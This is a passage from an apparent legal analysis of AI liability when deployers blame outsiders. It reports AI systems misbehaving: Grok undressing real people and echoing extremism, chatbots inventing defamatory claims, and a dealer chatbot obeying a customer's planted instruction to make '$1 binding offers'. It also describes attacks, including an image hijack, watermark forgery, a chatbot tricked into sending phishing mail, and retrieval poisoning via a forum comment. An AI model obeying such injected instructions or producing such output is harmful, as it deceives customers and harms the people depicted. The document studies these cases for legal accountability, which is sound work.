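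Article 50 is meant to help people recognise AI-made content, whichever company's system made it. If an attacker adds a watermark to a real photograph, a detector will wrongly label the photograph as AI-made, and a regulator could count this as a failure of reliability. If an attacker generates a nude and adds the shop's watermark, the detector correctly labels the picture as AI-made, which is what Article 50 mainly requires, but identifies the wrong company. The shop's best argument is that the code's free tool is supposed to show whether content came from a particular provider's system, and a forged watermark makes that result false.

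Forgery is a larger problem for California's rule because its hidden disclosure must name the company. That requirement makes the name more useful both to people investigating a picture and to someone who wants to frame the company.

The free detection tools could also make forgery easier. Tripwire-WM assumes that an attacker cannot query the detector, since repeated answers would help the attacker learn how to fool it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a public detector would have to limit queries. California lets companies restrict access to the tool in response to demonstrable security risks. A company could use this to block someone who submits thousands of slightly different pictures, though an attacker with many accounts might still avoid the block.

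The code may help a deployer preserve evidence. PLMJ notes that the code allows people to export a detection result with a digital signature, an identifier, a timestamp and a hash of the file. Both sides in a dispute could then agree on which file the detector checked and what it reported, even if they disagreed about whether the watermark was genuine.

### Origin and authorship

Suppose the original attack on the shopper happens on a service with every one of these protections. The altered coat picture makes the shop's model draw a nude, and the service adds its watermark and its signed credential. The draft picture was probably a nude too, so the stored summary fits and Tripwire-WM accepts the result as genuine. (If the attack had worked only on the final picture, the detector might wrongly report a forgery.)

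The detector would be right to accept it. The watermark and the credential show that the image came from the service, but not who chose the nudity, because the service would have added the same marks if the shopper had requested a nude or the shop's staff had made one on purpose. California's hidden disclosure would include the company, the system, the version and the time, but nothing about the coat picture.

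C2PA also allows software to list the files that went into a picture, so the shop could add a hash of the coat picture to the credential's signed statements. An investigator who later found the same file on the attacker's website could show that it had gone into the shopper's image. The hash would not reveal who had altered the file, and it would not match if the website had since compressed its copy.

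## Tay, Grok and company chatbots steered by outsiders

A chatbot that posts publicly under its own name needs no watermark, because everyone can see which company runs it. When a post causes offence, people argue about whose input determined it, and deployers often say that users manipulated the system. Microsoft said this about its chatbot Tay in 2016, and Elon Musk has said it several times about Grok. This explanation was more convincing for Tay than for most of what Grok produced.

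### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay wrote like a young American and adapted to the people who talked to it. Users soon found that they could get it to repeat their words, and some sent it racist and antisemitic remarks. Within hours, Tay went from repeating users to generating offensive material of its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* says Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets.

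When Tay repeated a user's sentence, the user had chosen every word, and Microsoft had built the system that published those words under Tay's name. Responsibility for other tweets is harder to assign. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler. The user chose the subject but didn't supply the link to Hitler. Tay may have picked that up from other users or from its original training data, and only someone with Microsoft's logs could determine which.

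Microsoft first blamed "a coordinated effort by some users" to abuse Tay's commenting skills. In a fuller account published a day later, Peter Lee, who ran the company's research division, still described a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability. But he wrote that Microsoft had made a critical oversight and took full responsibility for not foreseeing the possibility.

Lee's two claims are compatible. The users were responsible for what they fed Tay, and Microsoft was responsible for failing to anticipate it. The claim about Microsoft is close to the foreseeability test in negligence law. Lee also listed the company's preparations, including user studies and experience with XiaoIce, a similar chatbot with about 40 million users in China. That experience gave Microsoft some reason for confidence, but it was a poor guide to Twitter because Chinese social networks are heavily censored.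 After Tay, a company that launched a chatbot on a public network could hardly claim it had no warning of such abuse.

### What xAI and Musk said about Grok in 2025

Grok is a chatbot built by Musk's company xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. People can use it through an app, a website or X, Musk's social network, where anyone who mentions the Grok account in a post may get a public reply. In 2025, xAI or Musk had to explain its behaviour at least four times:

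- In February, users found that Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model, told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone.
- In May, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about other subjects. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt at about 3:15 in the morning. It did not name the person.
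- In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said it had been too compliant with users' prompts and too easy to manipulate. Three days later, xAI blamed an update to its own code.
- In November, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, among other compliments. Musk said that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated it.

In its February and May explanations, xAI was admitting to poor control over its own staff rather than describing a hijack, because the person who changed the instructions apparently worked for the company. A business often has to answer for what employees do at work, even when they break its rules. The May explanation was also weaker because it was the second of its kind in three months.

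Musk and xAI explained the July incident with different emphases. According to xAI's apology, an update that was live for 16 hours restored old instructions for Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending people. Grok then echoed extremist posts. Musk was partly right to point to users, since they supplied the extremism, but by xAI's account the same posts would not have had this effect before the update. If changing the instructions stops the behavior and changing the users does not, whoever changed the instructions is mainly at fault.

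Musk's November explanation, that adversarial prompting was to blame, is the hardest to accept. The term normally means an input designed to defeat a model's safeguards, but some of the published exchanges began with simple comparisons, such as who was fitter. A model biased towards its owner would give the same answers. Musk gave no examples of the prompts he meant.

After the May episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompt, review every change to it and monitor the chatbot around the clock. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders check whether it explains the chatbot's behavior, but that would not have been enough in July, when part of the cause was in unpublished code.

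### Sexualised images of real people

On or around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that X users could use Grok to edit pictures posted on the network. Many used it to undress people in them. Computer Weekly reports that AI Forensics, a research group, analysed 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok from the week around New Year. Over half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

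The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. The group extrapolated these figures from a sample, and not all sexualised images are illegal.

X and Elon Musk placed responsibility on users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X warned at the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On 14 January, Musk wrote that Grok makes images only at users' request and refuses illegal requests. He acknowledged that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected, and said that xAI fixes such bugs immediately.

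Musk's distinction between an ordinary request and an attack is useful, but much of the evidence counts against him. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that a picture and a few words were enough to produce the images. The number of images also suggests that users didn't need an attack. They made 270,000 a day, so any trick they needed must have been so easy and so widely known that the company could have found it by reading its own social network.

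Grok's design also encouraged compliance. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) summarises the complaint that Virginia's attorney general filed against Musk's companies in November 2026. Virginia alleges that Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and to treat words such as "teenage" or "girl" as not necessarily meaning a child. The companies also advertised a "spicy mode", which Virginia says they built to produce nudity. If a model follows such instructions when a stranger asks it to undress a woman in a photograph, it is working roughly as its deployer set it up to.

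Some users did trick the system. Virginia alleges that people openly traded jailbreaks to get past what limits Grok had, and that the companies were slow to respond. xAI can fairly say that somebody defeated a safeguard to make the jailbroken images. No published figure shows what share of the 3 million images were made this way. A court would have to separate them from the rest using the prompts, which xAI holds.

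In both groups the user wanted the image, unlike the shopper in the try-on example. The person harmed was usually a stranger whose photograph the user had found online. She had no contact with Grok, and the harm to her was the same whether the user had used a jailbreak or simply asked.

### The Amsterdam judgment

The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* of 26 March 2026 is the most detailed ruling so far. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online sexual abuse, asked for an order to stop Grok from undressing people without their consent and from making child sexual abuse material. The companies replied that they wanted the same thing and had already done enough.

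The companies strengthened protections for children on 4 January, limited image generation on X to paying users on about 9 January, and announced on 14 January that Grok's account on X would no longer edit real people into revealing clothes. Two days later, The Guardian reported that Grok could still turn photographs of fully clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis, and could post these on X. The companies said they had put stricter limits in place worldwide by 20 January.

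On 6 March, their lawyers categorically rejected any suggestion that Grok could still make intimate images of real people without consent. On 9 March, Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a man and asked, in plain words, for a video of him undressing. Grok made it without checking whether he had agreed. (The judge described the denial and the test as falling on the same day, although the judgment elsewhere dates the letter to 6 March.)

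The companies tried Offlimits' prompts and reported that Grok refused them on X. The judge rightly did not think this settled the matter. The same request can succeed once and fail the next time, and the company may have changed the system in between. The safeguards also seemed not to cover Grok's separate app. The companies had not tested prompts that mentioned children's ages, because the law forbids it, so they had little basis for saying that such images were impossible to make. The judge also found that claim hard to reconcile with their argument that nobody could guarantee perfect compliance.

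The defendants' main legal defence was that the user makes the image and Grok is only the tool. The judge did not rule on that argument. The order concerned future images, and xAI was the appropriate party to prevent them because it controlled what Grok could do, whether or not it was liable for earlier images. Arguing that someone manipulated the model is much less useful against this kind of order than against a claim for damages, because a deployer that is not at fault for past attacks may still be the only party able to prevent further ones.

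The court prohibited xAI from generating or distributing images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and from producing or offering child sexual abuse material there. It also barred two X companies from offering Grok on the network while the violations continued. Each of the three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day it disobeys, up to €10 million. The judge noted that the companies would owe no penalties if the safeguards worked as they claimed.

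The order's geographic reach is debatable. In Tech Policy Press' *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content*, a lawyer for Offlimits says the companies must stop offering the function everywhere, since someone in another country could use it to digitally undress a Dutch resident. The companies might instead try to refuse only pictures of Dutch residents, but it is hard to see how Grok could tell where the person in a photograph lives.

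### Regulators and other lawsuits

Regulators had made no final decision by early December 2026. Ofcom (2026), which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, opened an investigation on 12 January into X, where the images appeared. X announced new restrictions on 14 January, and the next day Ofcom called them "a welcome development" but continued its investigation. According to a timeline from Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided in February that xAI, which built the image generator, was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, and announced that its staff would test Grok on X using accounts of their own.

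Ofcom has since narrowed the case, setting aside the duties that specifically protect children. It made no findings on them. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, now focuses on whether X met its duties to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but has not yet issued a provisional finding.

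The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle wrote about the investigation. In the meantime, a separate EU ban on AI "nudification" systems has taken effect. Malaysia and Indonesia acted faster, announcing temporary bans on Grok in January.

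These investigations concern whether X took adequate precautions, including against users who set out to misuse the service. X could still argue that a particular trick was too obscure to foresee, but it could not say the same of a request to remove someone's clothes.

In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, and by late November it had brought at least three such cases against users. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that xAI was itself facing lawsuits that argued the company was responsible. xAI's suits against users are consistent with its position in Amsterdam that the user makes the image. But winning them would not clear xAI, because both the user who requests an image and the company that supplies it can be liable. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s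 CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) adds that Musk had promoted the trend for such images, which makes it awkward to put all the blame on the people who joined in.

The people in the pictures have sued too. Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026) describes a claim by the Labour MP Jess Asato asking the court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. In the United States, several people allege that Grok is directly responsible for naked images based on photographs of them as children, according to Hutchinson's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (2026).

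Virginia and Oregon, which sued on 23 November, have avoided much of the argument about who made the images by relying on consumer protection law. One of Virginia's main allegations is that the companies misled the public about their safeguards, including in the January announcements. If the announcements were false, the companies are responsible for them whoever typed the prompts, so a deployer's public explanation can create a separate legal risk. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation.

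The companies reply that they test and adjust their protections "as abusers change tactics", act against offending accounts and notify the police.

### Messages sent from a company's own address

People who saw a Grok image on X could often see the request above it, but someone who receives a message from a customer-service chatbot may see only the company's name.

*Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes tests that De Ceukelaire presented at a security conference that summer. One company's chatbot could email customers a copy of their conversation and continue it by email, but it did not properly check who was writing to it. By posing as a customer, the tester got the chatbot to send that customer a phishing message from the company's real support address. Phishing messages are designed to trick recipients into giving something away.

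Checking the sender's address, the usual advice about phishing, would not have helped here because the company's own system sent the message from a genuine address. The recipient had also done nothing to bring it about, unlike the shopper in the try-on example, who had uploaded the coat picture. Because the chatbot mistook the tester for the customer, the company's log might also mislead its staff by showing the victim asking for the message that was used against her.

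Outsiders can also get a company's chatbot to mislead customers without contacting those customers themselves. Some chatbots look up answers on the company's website, which may include a forum where anyone can comment. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe a planted comment about a discount code that did not exist. Once the comment was in the chatbot's database, a customer who asked about discounts could receive the false offer, with the comment cited like any other company document. The customer would reasonably think the company had made the offer and then refused to honour it.

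These were tests rather than crimes, and the article does not name the companies. The research earned more than $50,000 in total from bounties, which companies pay to people who report security flaws. A company that pays a bounty in effect accepts responsibility for fixing the flaw. But Ayoub and De Ceukelaire write that most security teams would treat the simplest version, misuse of the transcript feature, as useful information rather than something urgent. If criminals later exploited the flaw, a company that had treated a report of it this way would have trouble claiming that the attack was unexpected.

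### When to believe a deployer that blames outsiders

A claim of manipulation is more believable when the manipulation was difficult. The altered coat picture qualifies, since someone had to build it with an image encoder and it looks like any other picture. A specialist found the chatbot flaws in a few weekends without automated scanning tools, which suggests moderate difficulty. Making Tay repeat a sentence or getting Grok to undress someone in an image took almost no skill. That ease does not make the users less to blame, but it weakens the deployers' claim that they could not have prevented the misuse.

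Earlier warnings matter as much. By December 2025, xAI had had four public embarrassments in a year, and its marketing had encouraged the kind of request that caused the fifth. Vergnolle adds that X never assessed Grok in its three annual risk reports to the European Union and rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She also cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

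Deployers sometimes mishandle private warnings. In December 2025 the security firm Pen Test Partners published flaws in the rail company Eurostar's chatbot, including ways around its safeguards. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* reports that Eurostar had accused the researchers of blackmail. In CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, one of them said that the company had ignored their first report, and that they still did not know how it had fixed the flaws or whether it had fixed them all. If someone had used those flaws to control what the chatbot said, a claimant's lawyer would have sought the unanswered report as evidence that Eurostar had been warned.

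How quickly a deployer repairs a system is good evidence of its attitude but weaker evidence of what went wrong. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day, which is easier to do with an experiment than with a product people pay for. X left image editing open to everyone for 11 days, and in June International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on Grok's platform. If a fault took only an afternoon to fix, the company could perhaps have fixed it before launch. A very fast repair can also destroy evidence unless the company keeps a copy of the old version.

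Published evidence has been the scarcest of all, and the public has had to rely largely on the companies' own descriptions of these attacks. X's explanation to its regulator, Ofcom, seems likely to stay private for now, because Ofcom cited an absolute exemption when it answered a freedom-of-information request about it. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet, since what they disclose can be used against them. xAI began publishing Grok's instructions to restore trust, and Virginia is now quoting published instructions in its lawsuit.

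In the Dutch case, the companies' own lawyers set a reasonable standard for evidence. When Offlimits told them that Grok could still undress people, they asked for the account, tool, exact prompts, dates and results so that they could investigate. Offlimits sent examples two days later. A deployer that blames manipulation could publish the same five details about the outputs it wants excused, or give them to a regulator or independent expert if publishing them would expose users or teach others the method.

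## Lawsuits in which the complainant is said to have induced the output

In court, a deployer may argue that the complainant manipulated the model. OpenAI has said this about The New York Times, and Google has said it about the activist Robby Starbuck.

A deployer may argue that the output would not have appeared without manipulation, or that nobody except the manipulator saw or believed it. The first argument concerns cause and the second concerns the audience, and therefore the harm. Either can be true without the other. Neither would work against the shopper in the try-on example, who knew of no manipulation and believed what she saw. The shop would have to blame a third party instead, which raises separate questions of negligence.

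### The "hacking" of ChatGPT

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles to train AI models. It attached Exhibit J, a collection of answers that closely matched published articles, as evidence that the models had retained some of the text. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), the newspaper got these answers by giving ChatGPT the first few words or sentences of an article.

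In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the New York Times's lawsuit. *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024), a post on the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes the company's claim that the Times "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". OpenAI said this person needed tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug, and used deceptive prompts. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) notes that OpenAI did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024) reports the Times's reply that it had only used the openings of its own articles, and that OpenAI was treating the detection of copying as wrongdoing.

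OpenAI's argument about causation is partly right. Prompts affect what a model produces, and few readers would paste in the start of an article to get the rest. But an opening sentence doesn't contain the paragraphs that follow it, and a model that wasn't trained on the article would continue it differently. The prompt explains why the model produced the text, but not how the model came to contain it. By calling the behaviour a bug, OpenAI also conceded that its product had a fault.

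The court has not decided whether the Times hacked anything. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let most of the case continue, including the claim that OpenAI contributes to copyright infringement by its users. Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets’ OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025) reports that he relied on the newspapers' examples and their allegations of widely publicised infringement by users. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true, so he did not need to decide how typical the examples were.

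An Ars Technica article quoted on Slashdot describes the newspaper's theory that OpenAI should be liable for users who manipulate ChatGPT to get around the paywall. This theory also makes the hacking plea awkward for OpenAI, because it makes manipulation part of the complaint. OpenAI would do better to argue that such manipulation is rare.

### How often ordinary users get copied articles

To find out how rare such output is, both sides needed records of ordinary people's conversations with ChatGPT. The newspapers first asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, and later accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step.

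The newspapers suing OpenAI took months to obtain even a sample of its ChatGPT logs. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output records that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected publicly that this invaded its users' privacy. It later resisted handing over the whole sample, offering instead to search it for conversations involving the newspapers' work. Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million logs with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that OpenAI had not explained why users would be at risk when a court order already protected the material. Judge Stein upheld the production order in January 2026.

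A full sample matters because a search finds only what someone thought to search for. It also gives the total number of conversations, which is needed to work out how often articles are copied in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in September, reports the results. It compares the real conversations with tests in which experts tried to make the models reproduce articles:

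| Who ran the test | Material | Verbatim copying found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | 20 million real conversations | 24 instances |
| OpenAI's expert | Over 68,000 answers to prompts about 710 articles | None |
| OpenAI's expert | Over 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 works | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Newspapers' experts | Over 250 million prompts, some to unreleased models | Parts of under 2.6% of the works, averaging under 4.4% of each affected work |

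The 24 instances amount to one in about 830,000 conversations. An expert for the Times and the Daily News group found almost the same rate. OpenAI also cites much lower figures from other newspapers' experts. The lowest, 0.000002%, would be less than one conversation in 20 million, so that expert must have counted something different or used a larger set. The longest passages the experts found in real chats were 29 and 43 words.

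These figures support OpenAI's claim that Exhibit J was unusual, but ChatGPT has so many users that the number of copies is not small. At the same rate, ten billion conversations would include about 12,000 instances. The count also covers only verbatim copying, while the newspapers also complain about close summaries and about answers that ChatGPT bases on articles it has just looked up online. In a November 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) said the newspapers and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample would contain relevant outputs, which would be 200 to 1,200 conversations, many more than 24.

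In July 2026, the news organisations suing OpenAI asked the court to bar the company from relying on the sample for any purpose (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the sampled conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They say this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked something up online. They also allege that OpenAI deleted billions of other conversations, including some that users had chosen to erase. If people who use ChatGPT to avoid paywalls are more likely to erase their chats, the sample would understate the copying, though nobody can check this from the missing records.

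OpenAI told the court in 2025 that it had no way to search a large set of conversations for particular content. According to News Plaintiffs, a company witness had testified that soon after the Times sued, OpenAI searched for the Exhibit J examples in the records of its API, the interface that lets other software use the models. The public version of the motion blacks out the details, but such a search may be how OpenAI knew that the Times had made tens of thousands of attempts. News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI has since destroyed nearly all its API records. If so, OpenAI supported its plea with records that were later unavailable for measuring how other API customers used the models.

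The newspapers want the judge to find, and tell the jury, that complete records would have shown substantial copying. The court does not appear to have ruled on the newspapers' accusations. OpenAI continued to rely on the sample in September.

Both sides have asked Judge Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. The most important is whether training on the articles was fair use, an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises the newspapers' argument that copying articles for training is itself infringement. If they are right, the hacking argument is no defence to that claim, because OpenAI made the training copies before anyone typed a prompt. The judge accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the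 Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026), and has not yet ruled.

### A false accusation that its reader did not believe

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the prompts were written by Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, and not by the complainant, a radio host named Mark Walters. Riehl was using ChatGPT in May 2023 to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages he pasted in from the legal complaint. He then supplied a link, and ChatGPT replied that it could not open it. When he tried again, ChatGPT invented a summary, which stated that the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

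OpenAI pointed to the warnings Riehl had received and to the instruction in its terms of use to check ChatGPT's output. This is weak support for the argument that Riehl caused the output. He ignored a warning, but he wanted a correct summary and never asked for an accusation against anyone. A careless user is different from a manipulator, and a company that offers a summarising tool should expect people to give it links.

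OpenAI's argument about the audience was much stronger. Riehl doubted the summary, established within about an hour and a half that it was false, and never published it. In May 2025, the Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for three reasons. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position, given the warnings and what he knew, would not have taken the output as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He had also suffered no harm for which he could recover damages, and admitted he had no actual losses.

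The ruling gives a deployer less protection when a reader believes the output. Its reasoning about warnings could still help, since most chatbots now carry them. But a general notice that answers may be wrong is less specific than a warning that the model cannot open the document it then appears to summarise. Courts outside Georgia don't have to follow the decision.

### Robby Starbuck's prompts

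Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. *Complaint* (Starbuck, 2025) describes outputs from Google's AI models that falsely linked him to sexual assault, a shooting and the Capitol riot of January 2021. The case is based on 22 outputs dated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Many came from Gemma, which Google offers mainly to software developers.

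Google moved to dismiss Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over AI outputs. It blamed the outputs on his "misuse of developer tools to induce hallucinations", according to Dataconomy's *Google says Robby Starbuck induced AI hallucinations in defamation case* (2025). It also said he had not given his exact prompts or identified anyone the outputs had misled. Starbuck's lawyer called the motion "victim blaming", according to Particle News' *Google moves to dismiss Robby Starbuck defamation suit over AI outputs*.

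The complaint gives the gist of a few questions. Someone asked Gemma how many victims Starbuck had, and it answered that at least eight women had come forward. Someone also asked whether he was in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and it replied that his name was in flight logs. The question about victims presupposes that he is guilty, which may have made a false answer more likely. But neither question was an instruction to invent anything, and a person who had heard a rumour might ask both. At least some of the outputs on 15 August answered a third party's questions, so Starbuck's own prompting can't directly explain all of that day's outputs.

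On 24 July 2026, the court refused to dismiss the case. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the judge's opinion, addresses the arguments that Starbuck had not alleged facts to support damages, publication or actual malice. Publication means the statement reached someone other than the person it concerns. Actual malice, which a public figure must prove, means the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

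To establish publication, Starbuck alleged that the false statements had reached his children and colleagues. He also alleged that two unnamed people had approached him, a woman who asked whether the assault allegations were true and someone who believed he had taken part in the riot. If he can prove this, he will have a reader who believed the model, which Walters lacked. Google could still try to exclude any output that only Starbuck saw, since a false statement made only to its subject is not defamation.

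Starbuck alleges that Google's AI said it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, which is the largest and least reliable of his figures. Google replied that he could not call its AI a habitual fabricator and also rely on this statement. That seems right, because a language model does not normally have access to a count of other people's conversations. Adams nevertheless listed the figure among the allegations that supported publication, because Delaware requires only that success be conceivable at this stage. He expressed no view on whether the allegations were true. Google had also assumed, for the motion, that an AI output can be defamatory. The ruling therefore leaves the misuse plea open.

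Starbuck's warnings to Google may matter more than his prompts. He complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, and sent letters that reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 outputs came after the second letter. Google first responded publicly that most of the allegations concerned its older chatbot Bard and a problem it had addressed in 2023, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. That response does not account for false statements made in 2025. But the judge had not seen the letters and did not know which statements they mentioned, and a warning about one falsehood may not give a company notice of another.

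The next stage should reveal more of the prompts, because each side can demand records from the other. Google may have some of them if people used Gemma through its website. But people can also download Gemma and run it on their own computers, and Google would then have no record of what they typed. In that case Starbuck or the other users would have to supply the full conversations, and a court could reasonably give less weight to an output submitted without its prompt.

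### A car for one dollar

A customer who dictates a chatbot's answer has a much weaker case. In December 2023, Chris Bakke, a technology executive, told the sales chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree with everything he said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. He then asked to buy a new Chevrolet Tahoe, which costs tens of thousands of dollars, for $1. The chatbot agreed and added the words he had given it. Bakke posted the exchange online as a joke, and the dealer withdrew the chatbot. Bakke did not get the car, and no lawsuit seems to have followed.

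If he had tried to enforce the deal, the fact that a machine made the offer would not have been enough to defeat his claim, because American law allows software to make contracts for a business without an employee reviewing each one. The price would not necessarily have defeated it either, since courts seldom ask whether a bargain is fair. The dealer had also put the chatbot on its website to talk to customers about buying cars, and could have limited what it said.

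Bakke would have difficulty holding the dealer to the chatbot's answer, because contract law goes by what a reasonable person in the customer's position would have understood. He knew that his own instruction had made the chatbot agree, so its answer gave him no information about what the dealer was willing to sell. Even without the instruction, he should have realized from the price that something was wrong. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, an English case from 1939, a seller of hare skins mistakenly quoted a price per pound instead of per skin, and the court did not let the buyer enforce the offer because he must have noticed the mistake.

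The argument about audience works well here because the only person claiming to rely on the offer had written it himself. Many others saw his post, but they could tell it was a joke, and the chatbot had not made them an offer.

Less extreme cases would be harder for the dealer. Suppose a customer haggles for half an hour and the chatbot takes 10% off the price. The customer's persistence helped cause the discount, but people also haggle with human car salespeople, and 10% is a believable reduction. The dealer would need to show that the customer knew, or should have known, that the chatbot had no authority to agree. The dealer should not be able to defend itself by calling ordinary bargaining "manipulation".

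### A refund that the customer believed in

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers and did nothing to influence its answer. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He bought full-price tickets, applied, and learned that the airline did not give the reduction after travel.

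In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. A tribunal in British Columbia described this as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

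Air Canada could not have succeeded with either plea, because Moffatt had asked an ordinary question, believed the false answer, and spent money as a result. His claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which required him to show that he had reasonably relied on the answer. Bakke could not have shown reasonable reliance, however careless the dealer had been.

Moffatt supported his claim with a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A screenshot of Bakke's last message and the reply would also have shown a company's chatbot making a customer a promise, but it would have left out his earlier message telling the chatbot what to say. A deployer that suspects a complainant of giving similar instructions needs the whole conversation, and it should be willing to produce that conversation if the complainant says that nothing was left out.

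## Negligence when a wrongdoer intervenes: English and American law

The shopper in the try-on example did nothing to bring about the nude image, so the shop can only blame the attacker. The shopper will reply that the shop should have stopped the attack. Judges have ruled on similar arguments in cases about stolen buses, unlocked front doors and unguarded hallways, but have had little chance to do so in cases about AI.

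### The UK statement of July 2026

The fullest English guidance is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement on liability for AI harms, published on 7 July 2026. The Taskforce is a panel of barristers, other lawyers and academics led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. Its statement does not bind any court, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya predicts in its summary, *AI and liability* (2026), that judges will find it persuasive. The statement covers only defendants who did not intend harm, such as the shop and the developer, so it excludes the attacker.

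Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the conclusion that a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses an AI system, unless the system was "obviously dangerous" or the defendant could and should have prevented the misuse. It also quotes the conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm that a system causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

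The taskforce bases the first conclusion on a comparison with knives. A knife manufacturer knows that some customers will stab people, but the criminal's independent decision normally breaks the chain of causation. An AI system's own "decision" is different because, as Freshfields explain, there might otherwise be nobody to hold responsible. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes the taskforce's comparison of an AI system with a child, whose actions do not usually break the chain even when deliberate.

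### Misuse or an autonomous act?

A hijack does not fit neatly in either category. The shop would call it misuse, because the attacker wanted a nude image to appear, prepared the coat picture for that purpose, and relied on an unsuspecting shopper to deliver it. Someone who posts poisoned chocolates is just as responsible even though a postman delivers them. On this reading, the shop is probably not liable unless the shopper can show that one of the two exceptions applies.

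The shopper would call it an autonomous act, because nobody who dealt with the shop misused the service. She uploaded a photograph of herself and a picture of a coat, which is what the service is for, and the attacker never contacted the shop. From her perspective, the system responded to an ordinary request by undressing her in the image. On this reading, the shop is probably liable unless acts of this kind were unforeseeable, which would be difficult to argue for a service that redraws people's bodies.

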